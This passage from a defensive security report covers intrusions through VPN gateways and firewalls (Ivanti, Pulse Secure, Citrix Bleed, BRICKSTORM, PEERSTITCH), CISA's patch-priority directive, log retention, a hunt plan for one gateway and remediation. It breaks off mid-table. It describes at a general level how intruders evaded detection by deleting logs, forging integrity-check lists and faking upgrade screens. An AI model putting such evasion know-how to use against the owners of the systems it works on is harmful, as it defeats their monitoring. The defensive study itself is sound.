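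To reconnect a device, agencies had to export its settings, factory-reset it, rebuild it with a supported software version and reimport the settings. They then had to replace the certificates, keys and passwords. They also had to assume that intruders had taken over the domain accounts associated with the device, and to reset those accounts' passwords twice by 1 March. Microsoft recommends a double reset because directory servers can be slow to copy the first change to one another.

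Ivanti reported another flaw on 8 February, less than a week after the deadline. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* gave agencies that had already reconnected their devices until 12 February to install the new update, and required them to install later updates within 48 hours of release. Agencies that had not yet reconnected avoided this extra round of work.

Disconnecting the gateway stops new attacks through it, including those that use unannounced flaws. It does not remove an intruder who has already moved to other systems, so CISA told agencies to keep searching everything that had been connected to the gateway. Remote staff may also be unable to work as soon as it is disconnected.

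A company can roughly compare the cost of disconnecting its gateway with the cost of an intrusion. If a day without the gateway costs $100,000 in lost work and an intrusion would cost $20 million, disconnecting is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day is above 0.5%. That chance is hard to estimate, but it could easily exceed 0.5% once attackers are widely exploiting a flaw that has no reliable mitigation. For an AI developer whose models are worth far more than $20 million, disconnecting would be worthwhile at a much lower probability.

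Disconnecting a load balancer in front of a public product is harder to justify, because it takes the product offline. In either case, the company should decide in advance who may disconnect a device without asking anyone else, because the team may otherwise spend the first night of an attack trying to reach an executive.

### Pulse Secure and the passwords that still worked

The flaw in Pulse Secure gateways that Tsai and Chang reported in 2019 let anyone on the internet read files from the device without logging in. It had no workaround, so only the April update protected a device. CISA's *Continued Exploitation of Pulse Secure VPN Vulnerability* cites a Bad Packets scan that still found more than 14,500 vulnerable servers on 24 August, four months after the update. The number had fallen to 3,623 by January 2020, according to Security Affairs' *CISA warns that Pulse Secure VPN issue CVE-2019-11510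 is still exploited*. By then, criminals were using the flaw to install ransomware.

*Continued Threat Actor Exploitation Post Pulse Secure VPN Patching* describes a test network that CISA built to find out what an attacker could read. The testers recovered users' directory passwords in plaintext. They also recovered the password of the domain administrator account used to connect the gateway to the directory, even though they had deliberately not saved that password on the device.

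CISA also investigated break-ins at companies and government bodies that had patched their gateways months earlier. The intruders logged in through the VPN with stolen passwords and hid their location with anonymising services. Antivirus software and endpoint agents did not detect them, because they used real accounts and legitimate remote-access tools. One intruder installed ransomware at hospitals and US government bodies. The same intruder failed 30 times to get into another victim's network, then tried to sell the stolen credentials.

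CISA advised owners who found evidence of exploitation to change every password in the directory, including administrator and service account passwords. Many owners could not have found such evidence, because the gateway logged unauthenticated requests only if a setting for this was on. The NSA had earlier advised owners to reset passwords before reconnecting an updated gateway, which was safer because it did not depend on the logs.

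State intruders also returned to the Pulse Secure VPN. The US health department's *Pulse Secure Vulnerabilities Analyst Note* says Mandiant saw a group it called UNC2630 target American defence companies from August 2020 to March 2021. Mandiant suspected that UNC2630 worked for the Chinese government and thought it might be connected to APT5, which had exploited the 2019 flaw. The Record's *Chinese hackers used Pulse Secure VPN zero-day to breach US defense contractors* mentions a second group and victims in government organisations around the world.

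In *Check Your Pulse*, Perez, Jones and colleagues (2021) found that the intruders had used both older flaws and a zero-day. Even owners who had installed every update were exposed to the zero-day, while the intruders could use the older flaws against owners who had not updated. Once inside, the intruders used several techniques to bypass both passwords and second login factors, and some of their changes survived upgrades.

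Pulse Secure disclosed the zero-day on 20 April 2021, before it had a patch. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, and customers had only a workaround and a new integrity checker (Rapid7, 2021). The patch came on 3 May, so customers who needed the gateway had to rely on the workaround for 13 days.

*Re-Checking Your Pulse* (Perez, Jones and colleagues, 2021), published a month after the disclosure, added technology, transport and financial companies to the list of victims. Mandiant's investigators also saw UNC2630 return to dozens of compromised gateways between 17 and 20 April, just before the announcement, and remove some of its implants. An owner who checked one of those gateways on 21 April could have found fewer traces than a week earlier.

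### Three Citrix campaigns

Citrix took more than a month to start patching a flaw it announced on 17 December 2019. The flaw let an outsider without an account run code on the company's load balancers and gateways. Positive Technologies, whose researcher had found it, estimated that at least 80,000 companies were at risk. Citrix published a mitigation, but released the first patches only on 19 January 2020 and the last on 24 January.

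There was little sign of attacks for the first three weeks. Around 10 January, several people published working attack code and mass exploitation began. Citrix then found that its mitigation did not work properly on some builds of one version, so an owner could have followed the instructions and still been exposed.

In mid-January the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre advised organisations to consider switching the devices off. Ministries, municipalities and hospitals did so, and the Dutch motoring association warned of heavier traffic because so many people would have to travel to the office. The disruption lasted only days because the patches were almost ready.

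FireEye found at least one intruder who broke into Citrix devices, deleted other attackers' malware and blocked further use of the flaw, but installed a hidden way back in. An owner who looked only for the common malware might have concluded that the device was clean. FireEye also saw APT41, a group it links to both Chinese state espionage and crime for profit, start exploiting the flaw on 20 January. The first patches had come out only a day earlier, and the owners APT41 attacked had not yet had time to install them.

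The second campaign involved a zero-day that Citrix patched on 13 December 2022. It affected devices that exchange login confirmations with a separate identity service. That arrangement can keep passwords off a gateway, but it also adds code that attackers can exploit. Citrix reported a small number of targeted attacks and offered no workaround. The newest major version, 13.1, did not have the flaw, so owners already running it only had to confirm their version.

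The same day, the NSA published guidance for finding intruders and named APT5 as a group that had shown it could compromise these devices, but it did not name any victims. It advised owners to compare important system files with known good copies, look for unusual behaviour in the logs and search for traces of the group's tools. It recommended patching as only part of the response, and advised owners who found signs of an intrusion to restore the device to a known good state.

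The third flaw, which became known as Citrix Bleed, showed why administrators have to end active sessions as well as install the patch. It let someone who had not logged in read parts of a device's memory, which could contain session tokens. Citrix released a patch on 10 October 2023. A week later, Mandiant reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since late August and that stolen tokens still worked after the update.

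Suppose an intruder copied an engineer's session token on 9 October and the company updated its gateway the next day. The update stopped the gateway from leaking more memory, but the token belonged to a valid session, so the intruder could still use it on 11 October, possibly even if the engineer had changed her password.

Citrix published instructions for ending all sessions on 23 October, 13 days after the patch. Between 16 and 19 October, an intruder had already entered the systems of the American cable company Comcast and probably taken data on about 36 million customers. Comcast said this happened before it mitigated the flaw, but did not make clear whether it had already installed the patch. American and Australian agencies later reported that affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group had also exploited Citrix Bleed in attacks, including one on Boeing's parts business.

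Most of the publicly identified attackers were criminals. Mandiant listed technology companies and government bodies among the early victims, but did not attribute the first attacks to a state. When Citrix disclosed a similar flaw in June 2025, it immediately told customers to end sessions after updating.

### How long the window stays open

These campaigns show how much the order of events can vary:

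| Flaw | First known attacks | Patch | Attacks began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse Secure, 2019 | July or August 2019 | 24 April 2019 | At least two months after the patch |
| Citrix, 2019–2020 | About 10 January 2020 | 19–24 January 2020 | One to two weeks before |
| Citrix Bleed, 2023 | Late August 2023 | 10 October 2023 | About six weeks before |
| BeyondTrust, 2026 | 29 August 2026 | Mid-October 2026 | Almost seven weeks before |
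| Ivanti, October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 13 October (part), by 31 October (all) | 12 days before the first patches |

These prominent cases don't show what is typical. More broadly, Mandiant estimated a mean time to exploit of minus 7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. Verizon found that owners took a median of 43 days to patch fully, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

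Adding the two figures is not a valid way to estimate how long a typical device is exposed, though the total of 50 days is a reasonable illustration of the scale of the problem. One of the figures is a mean, which a few extreme cases can shift a long way. Suppose attackers first exploited five flaws 60 days before the patch, 3 days before, on the same day, 10 days after and 18 days after. The mean is 7 days before the patch, although attackers exploited only two of the five before a patch existed.

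The other figure is a median, so it does not show how long the slower half took. If three companies need 10, 43 and 200 days to patch, the median is 43 days but the mean is 84.

The samples also differ. Mandiant's figure covers flaws that attackers exploited, while Verizon's covers how long organisations take to finish patching many kinds of product. A company might update its only gateway on the first day and take six weeks to patch its last laptop. The first attack using a flaw also doesn't hit every organisation, so the days before a patch are much more dangerous for a likely target than for an average company.

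The 43-day median probably understates how long owners take to fix flaws. Verizon also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. A median that included the unfinished fixes would be longer than 43 days, so this one presumably covers only completed fixes.

Across the five invented flaws, a company that always patches after 43 days would be exposed to known attacks for a total of 250 days. If it patched after 3 days, the total would fall to 72, including 63 days before any patch existed. Fast patching would remove most of the exposure, but almost none of the part that comes from zero-days. To reduce that part, a company needs to expose fewer devices or limit what each one can reach.

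### How BOD 26-04 ranks patches

Few teams can install every patch within three days, so they have to prioritize. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04) of 10 June 2026 gives US civilian agencies a way to do this using four criteria: whether anyone on the internet can reach the device, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives total or partial control.

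An edge appliance usually has an exposed address, which settles the first question. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all sixteen combinations of answers, and these are the eight for exposed devices:

| What the flaw allows | Not on CISA's list | On CISA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Partial control, hard to automate | 60 days | 14 days |
| Partial control, easy to automate | 14 days | 3 days |
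| Total control, hard to automate | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Total control, easy to automate | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

The previous directive generally gave agencies 14 days to fix a newly listed flaw, whatever kind of device it affected. The new one requires faster patching of the worst flaws but lets agencies postpone many other patches. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports a CISA trial at one large agency in which only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait until the next major upgrade. CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions for each flaw, so an organisation has to answer only the one about exposure.

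This method does not directly use the severity score. The October Ivanti flaw scored 8.6 out of 10, below many flaws that attackers never use, but the directive puts it in the top group because attackers were exploiting it on exposed devices to gain total control. A deadline can also change suddenly. It shortens if CISA adds the flaw to the list, and may lengthen if the owner takes the device off the internet.

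The requirement to check for intruders is probably the most useful change, because attackers so often arrived before the patch. But *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, finds the directive vague about what the check involves and predicts that agencies will mostly search their logs for published signs of an attack. In the October Ivanti case, the intruder had deleted the relevant log entries. IANS also points out that the three days include weekends and holidays.

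The law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers are exploiting before CISA has listed them, or flaws without a patch. Both gaps would have mattered at the start of October, when attackers were using the Ivanti flaws and neither Ivanti nor CISA had issued a warning.

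Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the full deadlines. FedRAMP (2026) set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules. The directive doesn't apply to other companies, but an AI developer could use the table for its edge appliances with little effort, since it has only a few. It would still need its own rule for zero-days, such as disconnecting a gateway when attackers are exploiting a flaw and the maker has no reliable mitigation.

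### AI and the race to patch

One reason CISA (2026) gave for the new directive is that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks. Specialists used to need days or weeks to locate a flaw by studying its patch, and AI models can now do much of this work. *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)*, from WaterISAC, a group that shares threat information among water utilities, forecasts still faster attacks and cites the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as a reason.

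The evidence that AI can find flaws is stronger. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a preview version of its Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that some firewalls use. The flaw let a stranger crash a machine remotely, and OpenBSD's developers fixed it. Anthropic gave early access to the model to companies including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which both make edge appliances, so they could search their own products for flaws before attackers had similar tools.

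The number of patches has also risen sharply. Microsoft fixed 1,407 flaws in October 2026, more than in the whole of 2020, and 973 the month before. Those two months account for more than half of the year's total of just over 4,000. The flaws are not in edge appliances, and Greig's report doesn't say how Microsoft or others found them, though the timing fits a wave of discoveries by AI.

AI's effect on actual break-ins was less dramatic, at least up to 2025. Mandiant saw attackers using AI in several ways that year, including malware that queried language models while it ran, but did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The mean of minus 7 days describes a period before the strongest current models, so it is little evidence of how much they have changed the pace since.

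Makers have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code, can search a product for flaws before releasing it, and a single fix can protect every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the maker missed, and the intruder who stole F5's source code in 2025 can now search it with much better tools than existed then.

AI's effect on appliance owners depends mostly on how quickly they patch. When a maker uses AI to find a flaw before attackers do, a potential zero-day becomes a known flaw, which helps a company that installs the update within three days. A company that takes 43 days gives attackers six weeks to study the same update with AI, and it will also have many more updates to install.

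## Finding an intruder on a device that records little

The owner of a patched gateway still has to find out whether anyone got in before the patch. The gateway usually can't run an endpoint agent, and the intruder may still control it. Evidence is most reliable when the intruder had no chance to change it, so the search should start with records on other systems and end with what the gateway reports about itself.

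### Sources of evidence, from most to least trusted

The best records are logs that the gateway sent to another server as soon as it wrote them. Someone who later takes over the gateway can delete the copies stored there but not those on the other server. But the logs cover only what the device records, and an intruder with full control can make it send false entries or none. Mandiant advises setting an alert for any log source that stops unexpectedly. If a gateway normally sends entries every few seconds and then sends none for an hour, it has either a fault or an intruder.

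Other equipment, such as a switch or a second firewall, can record which addresses the gateway contacts. The gateway's management address, which administrators use, is the most useful to watch because it has few reasons to contact the internet. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) advises treating any connection from it to a destination outside the manufacturer's control as very suspicious. However, traffic records don't show what an encrypted connection carried, and some implants wait for instructions hidden in ordinary VPN traffic. If the gateway is the company's only connection to the internet, none of the company's other equipment can record the gateway's outside traffic.

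Servers and laptops record who logs in to them and from which address. A VPN gateway rarely needs to log in to a Windows computer, except to look up staff in the directory with its service account, so other logins from the gateway's own address may point to an intruder. Windows servers also keep a User Access Log, which often goes back much further than their ordinary logs, though it includes failed attempts. These records won't reveal an intruder who connects through the VPN with a stolen password, because that person gets the same kind of address as an employee. An intruder who takes over a server can also delete its logs.

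Copies of the gateway's memory and disk can reveal much more, but they are harder to get. A memory copy can contain an implant that never touched the disk, but it captures only one moment, and one taken after a restart is of little use. Disk copies can mislead. Mandiant describes a suspected state-sponsored group that stayed in some networks for years. It deleted its programs from the disk once they were running, changed the dates on files it had altered and removed login records. If the gateway's own software makes the copy, an intruder may be able to interfere with it. A virtual appliance is safer because the host machine can take the snapshot from outside.

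The version number, status page and built-in integrity checker are the least reliable evidence because they depend on software that the intruder may have altered. A warning from any of them is worth acting on, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the device has not been compromised.

### How Volexity found the 2024 Ivanti attacks

In the second week of December 2023, Volexity noticed someone moving between machines in a customer's network and leaving web shells on its web servers. A web shell is a small program that lets an outsider run commands on the server. Volexity traced the activity to the customer's Ivanti Connect Secure gateway, but the intruder had wiped the gateway's logs and turned logging off. Older network traffic records still showed suspicious connections to and from the gateway's management address as early as 3 December.

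The traffic pointed to the gateway but didn't show how the intruder had taken it over. According to Paganini, Volexity's analysts examined a copy of the gateway's memory, discovered that the intruder had used two zero-days together, and recreated the attack. One flaw let an outsider skip the login and the other let them run commands. The attack worked even on fully patched gateways. Ivanti expected to have complete fixes on 22 January 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Volexity Catches Chinese Hackers Exploiting Ivanti VPN Zero-Days*, but its first patches came out nine days after that date.

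Volexity named the intruder UTA0178 and had reason to believe it was a Chinese state-level group, according to iTnews' *Ivanti patches two exploited zero-day bugs*. Mandiant attributes the early attacks to UNC5221.

When Ivanti disclosed the flaws on 10 January, it knew of fewer than ten affected customers. Within a week, Volexity had scanned the internet for one web shell and found it on more than 1,700 gateways. Volexity suspected the real total was higher, since a scan for one web shell misses intruders who used something else. The victims ranged from small businesses to some of the world's largest companies and included government and military departments, national telephone companies, defence contractors, banks, and technology and aerospace firms. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, was also a victim, as was CISA. In late January, days after CISA had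 told others to protect their gateways, an intruder reached a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants.

Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues (2025) recall in *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* that UNC5221 was responsible for much of this wave, although other groups soon joined in. The group probably wanted to enter as many gateways as it could before their owners applied the mitigation. The date of entry is therefore a clue to the intruder's interest in a victim. A company UNC5221 entered in December was one of a few chosen targets, while one it entered in mid-January may have been part of the rush to beat the mitigation.

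### Two more flaws in three months

UNC5221 returned to the same product a year later. Wolfram and colleagues date the group's first use of a new zero-day to mid-December 2024. Ivanti disclosed and patched the flaw on 8 January 2025. It then knew of attacks on only a limited number of gateways, according to Kroll's *Ivanti Discloses Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2025).

The attack worked differently on each version of the software, so someone, probably the intruder, first sent the gateway a series of web requests to find out which version it ran. Such requests are a useful warning, particularly when they go through the versions in order and come from rented servers or an anonymising network. They arrive before the intruder controls the gateway, so if its web logs are sent elsewhere, the record of these requests will already have left the device.

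Once in control, the intruder stopped the gateway from sending logs and turned off one of its security features while installing malware. They then deleted log entries about crashes, failed integrity checks and the interruption to logging, and removed the files the gateway had saved when its software crashed. Finally, they turned the security feature back on. An administrator who logged in afterwards would have found a gateway that seemed to be working normally, with no obvious errors in its logs. The central log server could still have shown that the gateway had stopped sending logs.

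Some of the malware altered what the gateway reported about itself. When an administrator tried to install an upgrade, one program blocked it and displayed a convincing progress bar with 13 steps. It also changed the version number, so the gateway appeared to be running the new software when it was still running the old version. Another program recorded the user names and passwords of people who logged in. The intruder bundled the gateway's stored session data and disguised it as a style file for a web page, so it could be downloaded like any other part of the gateway's website.

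The second flaw shows how hard it can be for owners to recognise an urgent update. Ivanti fixed it on 11 February 2025 but considered it low-risk and did not disclose it until 3 April. CyberScoop reported that by then UNC5221 had studied the patch and worked out how to attack gateways that lacked it. Mandiant dates the first attacks to mid-March. Wolfram, Edie and colleagues (2025) report in *Suspected China-Nexus Threat Actor Actively Exploiting Critical Ivanti Connect Secure Vulnerability (CVE-2025-22457)* that the attacks affected version 22.7R2.5 and earlier, as well as the 9.x versions, which Ivanti no longer supported.

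In its 2026 report, Mandiant counts both flaws as zero-days, which is why UNC5221 is often said to have used two in three months. But SC Media quoted Mandiant's researchers calling the second an "n-day" when they announced it. "N-day" is more accurate, because a patch had been available for about a month before the first known attack. The distinction made little difference to customers who hadn't installed the patch, since Ivanti had given them no reason to treat it as urgent.

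In the second campaign, UNC5221 relied on the memory-only program and web server implant that Mandiant later described, and it aggressively cleaned up the disk, leaving little for a file comparison to detect. An external scan of the gateway would also miss an implant that opens no new port and responds only to a secret marker. In *Ivanti Releases Security Updates for Connect Secure, Policy Secure & ZTA Gateways* (2025), CISA separately addressed gateways whose owners had not updated them in February, since those had been open to attack before the announcement.

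### The dispute over the integrity checker

Ivanti's integrity checker compares each file's hash with the one recorded in a list, and the two no longer match if anyone has altered the file. A built-in version runs on the gateway at regular intervals, and owners can also install and run an external version.

On 29 February 2024, CISA and its partner agencies warned that intruders could deceive the checker. In several break-ins that CISA had investigated, the built-in checker and an earlier version of the external one had failed to detect the intrusion. CISA had also shown in a laboratory that an intruder might keep full control of a gateway even after a factory reset. Ivanti replied that neither it nor Mandiant nor CISA had seen this technique used against customers' live systems. It believed that an intruder who tried the technique remotely would lose their connection to the gateway.

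Ivanti's response covered only the laboratory work and didn't address the failures CISA had seen in real investigations. Volexity had also reported in January 2024 that the intruder had altered the built-in checker on a live gateway to always report no problems.

A year later, Wolfram and colleagues found intruders tampering with the list itself. The malware hashed the files it had changed and put the new hashes in the list so that the files would match. One program also created a new key and signed the altered list with it. This shows that intruders were trying to deceive the checker on customers' gateways by early 2025, though it doesn't prove that CISA's exact laboratory technique would have worked there.

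The same campaign is also good evidence for using the checker, whose results, together with other security products, helped Ivanti and its customers discover it. On one compromised gateway, the external scan stopped after a few of its usual steps. An administrator who looked only for a warning about a changed file could have missed this, so the output is worth comparing with that of a complete scan.

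Ivanti acknowledges that its integrity checker examines a device only as it is at the time of the scan, doesn't search for malware, and may find nothing if the intruder has restored the original files. An owner should run the external version and take any failure seriously, but shouldn't stop looking just because the scan passes.

### BRICKSTORM

From March 2025, Mandiant investigated long intrusions in the United States that used the BRICKSTORM implant. Yoder and colleagues list law firms, online software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms as the main victims. The Belgian security company NVISO found that spies had also used BRICKSTORM against European industries since at least 2022.

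BRICKSTORM runs on appliances from several manufacturers and lets an intruder route connections through the infected device. In several cases, the intruder installed it on a network appliance first and then moved to the company's VMware servers with valid credentials, which malware on the appliance had probably captured. In at least two cases, the intruder copied whole virtual servers that held passwords, such as the one that runs the company directory. The intruder never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran. In Mandiant's sample logs, the intruder deleted one copy less than half an hour after making it.

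In several cases, the group logged in to a company's internal code store with valid credentials and downloaded entire source code repositories as compressed files. It also read the email of developers and system administrators. At law firms, it mainly wanted information about US national security and international trade. It broke into software providers to reach their customers or the customer data they stored.

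A search for known signs of the group would have found very little, because Mandiant never saw it use the same malware file or the same control domain against two victims. In several cases, the intruder had also removed BRICKSTORM from the infected machines, and investigators found it only in old backups. After one victim began investigating, the intruder installed another copy on an internal server and set it to stay inactive until a date months later. The intruder evidently knew about the investigation, so a team that suspects a break-in should discuss it somewhere other than company email.

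The intruders' dwell time, the time they spent in a victim's network before being detected, averaged 393 days. The median across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days. Because the first figure is a mean and the second a median, a few very long cases could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

Yoder and colleagues attributed the campaign to UNC5221 and closely related groups. In its 2026 report, Mandiant attributed it to UNC6201, a group it tracks separately and also suspects of spying for China, and said the two groups' activity overlaps. An owner searching for BRICKSTORM should look for the same behaviour whichever group an advisory names.

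### How long to keep logs

In many of the BRICKSTORM cases, Mandiant could not determine how the intruder got in because the logs from that time no longer existed. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days to save money. If such a company discovers an intruder 393 days after the break-in, its logs cover less than a quarter of the intrusion.

| Logs kept for | Days missing from a 393-day intrusion | Share missing |
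|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 363 | 92% |
| 90 days | 303 | 77% |
| 360 days | 33 | 8% |
| 1 year | 28 | 7% |
| 2 years | 0 | 0% |

The first days of an intrusion matter most, because logs from those days show which flaw or password the intruder used. A company with 360 days of logs would have 92% of the record but, without those first days, might still be unable to tell whether the intruder could get in again the same way.

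Mandiant recommends keeping records of administrators' activity for at least a year, security events for 90 days, and informational logs that give context to other events for 30 days. These minimums would have been too short for the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. The administrators' records would have lacked its first four weeks, and the informational logs would have covered only its last month. They are still a sensible baseline for ordinary companies, most of which detect intruders much sooner.

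Mandiant also suggests adjusting the periods to how long a company usually takes to detect an incident. That works badly for state intrusions because a company that has never detected one has no figure to use, and an average from phishing and ransomware cases would be far too short. Even the 393 days comes only from intrusions that someone eventually found.

An AI developer should probably keep two years of logs from its gateway, login service, virtualisation servers and code store. If the gateway writes 2 gigabytes of logs a day, two years' worth is about 1.5 terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a year in ordinary cloud storage. Keeping all the logs instantly searchable costs far more, so the team can move older ones to cheaper storage as long as it has tested retrieving them.

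Endpoint agents on the servers around the gateway also keep detailed records only briefly. Alerts often remain available for 180 days or more, but the record of what ran on each machine typically lasts only 7 to 30 days. Mandiant recommends copying selected events, such as logins and newly started programs, to long-term storage.

### PEERSTITCH

Keeping logs longer can't recover activity that a device never logged. In October 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described an implant for FortiGate firewalls that was designed to leave almost no traces. Unit 42 had found the implant while investigating a September 2024 break-in at a company that runs telecommunications services for clients, according to The Hacker News' *PEERSTITCH Malware Deployed via FortiOS Flaw Bypasses Checks on Tagged VPN Sessions* (2026).

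The intruder began with FortiManager, a Fortinet product that manages many firewalls from one place. They took from it the settings of more than 500 firewalls belonging to the company and its clients, along with encrypted passwords, private keys and maps of internal networks. They then set up their own VPN connections and exploited a second flaw to install PEERSTITCH.

PEERSTITCH stays in memory and leaves no permanent program on the disk. It communicates through the traffic of the firewall's own software. Because it opens no new port and starts no connections, neither a scan of the firewall nor a search for unusual outgoing traffic will find it. It altered two running programs, one that handles logging and one that handles the IPsec key exchange. It could then let VPN sessions with a certain tag bypass the normal checks.

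A company could probably still detect such sessions by checking another system's records. If a separate login service approves every VPN user, a session on the gateway with no matching approval needs an explanation. The intruder might keep the session out of the gateway's logs, but any server they logged in to would record an address from the VPN's range at a time when no employee was using that address.

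Mandiant had investigated the first stage of similar break-ins two years earlier. Google reported in October 2024 that a group it called UNC5820 had been exploiting the FortiManager flaw since at least 27 June, and that more than 50 devices might be compromised. Mandiant examined the memory of compromised FortiManager devices and found no malware, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the ‘mass exploitation’ of FortiManager appliances*. At the telecommunications company, the implant was on a firewall, so finding no malware on a FortiManager device would not have ruled out implants on the firewalls it managed.

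The flaw that allowed the intruder to install PEERSTITCH has a severity score of only 5.4, because an attacker needs high privileges on the firewall to use it. Fortinet patched it in April 2026, about 19 months after the break-in. Arghire describes the attackers as state-sponsored, while The Hacker News refers only to a suspected advanced group, and neither report names a country. Only one victim is publicly known. The implant is so hard to find that it could be on other firewalls, but nobody has published evidence of how widely the group used it.

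### What makers should let owners see

Owners can't solve all of these problems themselves, because the makers decide what an appliance records and who can examine it. In February 2025, Britain's NCSC and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States set out minimum features for makers to build in and buyers to look for. NCSC's *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications* covers features for logging and for copying memory and disks.

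The agencies want appliances to record logins, web requests, the programs that run, and any code those programs load. They also want appliances to log changes to important files, showing the settings before and after each change. Other events to log are software updates (even failed ones), configuration exports, and attempts to delete logs.

The device should send its logs to a central server almost immediately over an encrypted connection. It should also send a regular "heartbeat" message, even when there are no new logs, containing its version number, the time of its last restart and a hash of its current settings. If a gateway sends a heartbeat every minute and the server raises an alert after three are missed, an intruder who blocks everything the gateway sends to the server will set off an alert within a few minutes. An intruder with full control of the device could forge the heartbeats,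 but that takes more work and knowledge of the product than blocking them.

The agencies also want owners to be able to copy an appliance's memory, running programs, network connections and entire storage, and to decrypt the result. They acknowledge that intruders could misuse this feature, so it needs strong access controls and should log each use.

In July 2026, a technical director at the NCSC wrote that investigators still often had to reverse-engineer a product or find a flaw in it before they could examine it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Embed ‘Forensic Observability’ in Network Devices*. He rejected makers' concerns that better access would help attackers, put customers off or be too difficult to build. On the first concern, the sealed design has clearly not kept skilled intruders out of memory, though it has kept out most owners. A badly protected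 tool for collecting forensic data would still be a new risk. The NCSC and its partners are working on a model design that makers can follow.

The guidance is voluntary, and a company buying one gateway can't enforce it. But before buying, the company can ask each maker to demonstrate how a customer would copy the device's memory and what the central log server would receive if someone changed an administrator's password.

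### A hunt plan for one gateway

Suppose the AI developer with 300 staff wants to check its firewall, which is also its VPN gateway. The team has no evidence of a break-in but is uneasy about a zero-day in a similar product. The plan below adapts Mandiant's BRICKSTORM checklist to a single device and adds a comparison of VPN sessions with approved logins.

| Step | Where to look | What needs an explanation | Possible innocent cause |
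|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the gateway's addresses, including the VPN range | Inventory, switch settings | An address nobody recognises | An old test connection |
| 2. Look for gaps in its logs | Central log server | Silence outside planned maintenance | A network fault |
| 3. Check connections that the management address started | Switch or second firewall, records of domain lookups | Any destination except the maker and the company's own servers | Crash reports sent to the maker |
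| 4. Check logins from the gateway's own addresses | Windows logs, User Access Logs, endpoint agents | Anything except directory lookups by the service account | A vulnerability scanner |
| 5. Match VPN sessions to approved logins | Gateway logs, login service | A session without an approval, or one account in two distant places | An employee travelling |
| 6. Check the systems an intruder would want | Logs from virtualisation servers, the code store and email | A copied server that someone soon deleted, downloads of whole repositories, or an application reading many mailboxes | Backups, or a new engineer |
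| 7. Copy and examine memory and disk | Host snapshot or the maker's tool, old backups | Unknown programs or altered files | An official hotfix |
| 8. Run the external integrity checker | The maker's tool | A mismatch, or a scan that ends early | A mismatched version of the tool |

The team should search back at least to the first known attack on the product, and further if the logs cover it. They can probably do the first six steps in a few days without interrupting anyone's work. They should not restart the firewall before step seven. If they already have a specific reason to suspect an intruder, they should copy the memory first, because an implant there could disappear at any time.

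The team should assign someone to explain each odd result. An engineer who downloaded 40 repositories on a Sunday night can usually confirm it by phone in a minute. If nobody can explain a login from the gateway to a server, the team should preserve the logs and copies and bring in outside investigators before changing anything on the device. Mandiant saw the BRICKSTORM group copy servers mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is the working day in China. An American company could reasonably start with activity at those hours, though the timing is weak evidence of who was responsible.

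A hunt that finds nothing makes an intrusion less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a team thinks there is a 2% chance of an intruder and a 60% chance that the hunt would find one, a clean result lowers the chance of an intruder to about 0.8%. Both inputs are guesses, since nobody seems to have published how often such hunts succeed. If the gateway sends no useful logs and can't produce a memory copy, the hunt would be much less likely to find an intruder, and a clean result would mean very little.

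The team should repeat the first six steps every three months and keep each memory and disk copy for at least two years. When researchers publish signs of a new implant, the team can search the old copies for those signs, even if the intruder has since removed the implant from the firewall.

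## Removing an intruder by updating, resetting or replacing the device

An owner who finds an implant on a gateway can restart, update, reset, reimage or replace the device. An update changes some of the maker's programs. A factory reset returns the settings to their defaults, usually by running software already on the device, so it can leave altered programs in place. Reimaging goes further, because it erases the disk and writes a new copy of the operating system. Which remedy works depends on where the implant is, and owners often can't find that out, so they may have to choose a stronger remedy than they can prove they need.

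### Where an implant can survive

The simplest implants, such as PEERSTITCH, exist only in memory, so a restart removes them. But the intruder can install them again a minute later if the owner hasn't first patched the flaw that let the intruder in.

To survive a restart, an implant needs a copy of itself on the disk and some way to run that copy. Intruders often add a line to a startup script or a list of scheduled jobs. Reimaging removes both the copy and the added line.

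Many of these implants also survive updates. An update replaces the manufacturer's software but has to keep the owner's settings, certificates and logs, so an implant stored among those files remains. Other implants interfere with the update or the restart to reinstall themselves.

The start-up code is a small program, often stored on its own chip, that runs first and loads the operating system. An implant there can alter the operating system every time it loads, so erasing the disk doesn't help. Many newer devices have Secure Boot, which checks the start-up code for the maker's digital signature and blocks the code if someone has changed it.

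Even a new device is not safe if the owner copies the old one's settings onto it, because they may include an extra administrator account, a rule that lets the intruder back in, or an implant.

The table gives a remedy for each of these cases, and for the passwords and other secrets that an intruder may have copied. An intruder who copied them still has them after the device is reset or replaced.

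| What the intruder left or took | Remedy | How to confirm that it worked |
|---|---|---|
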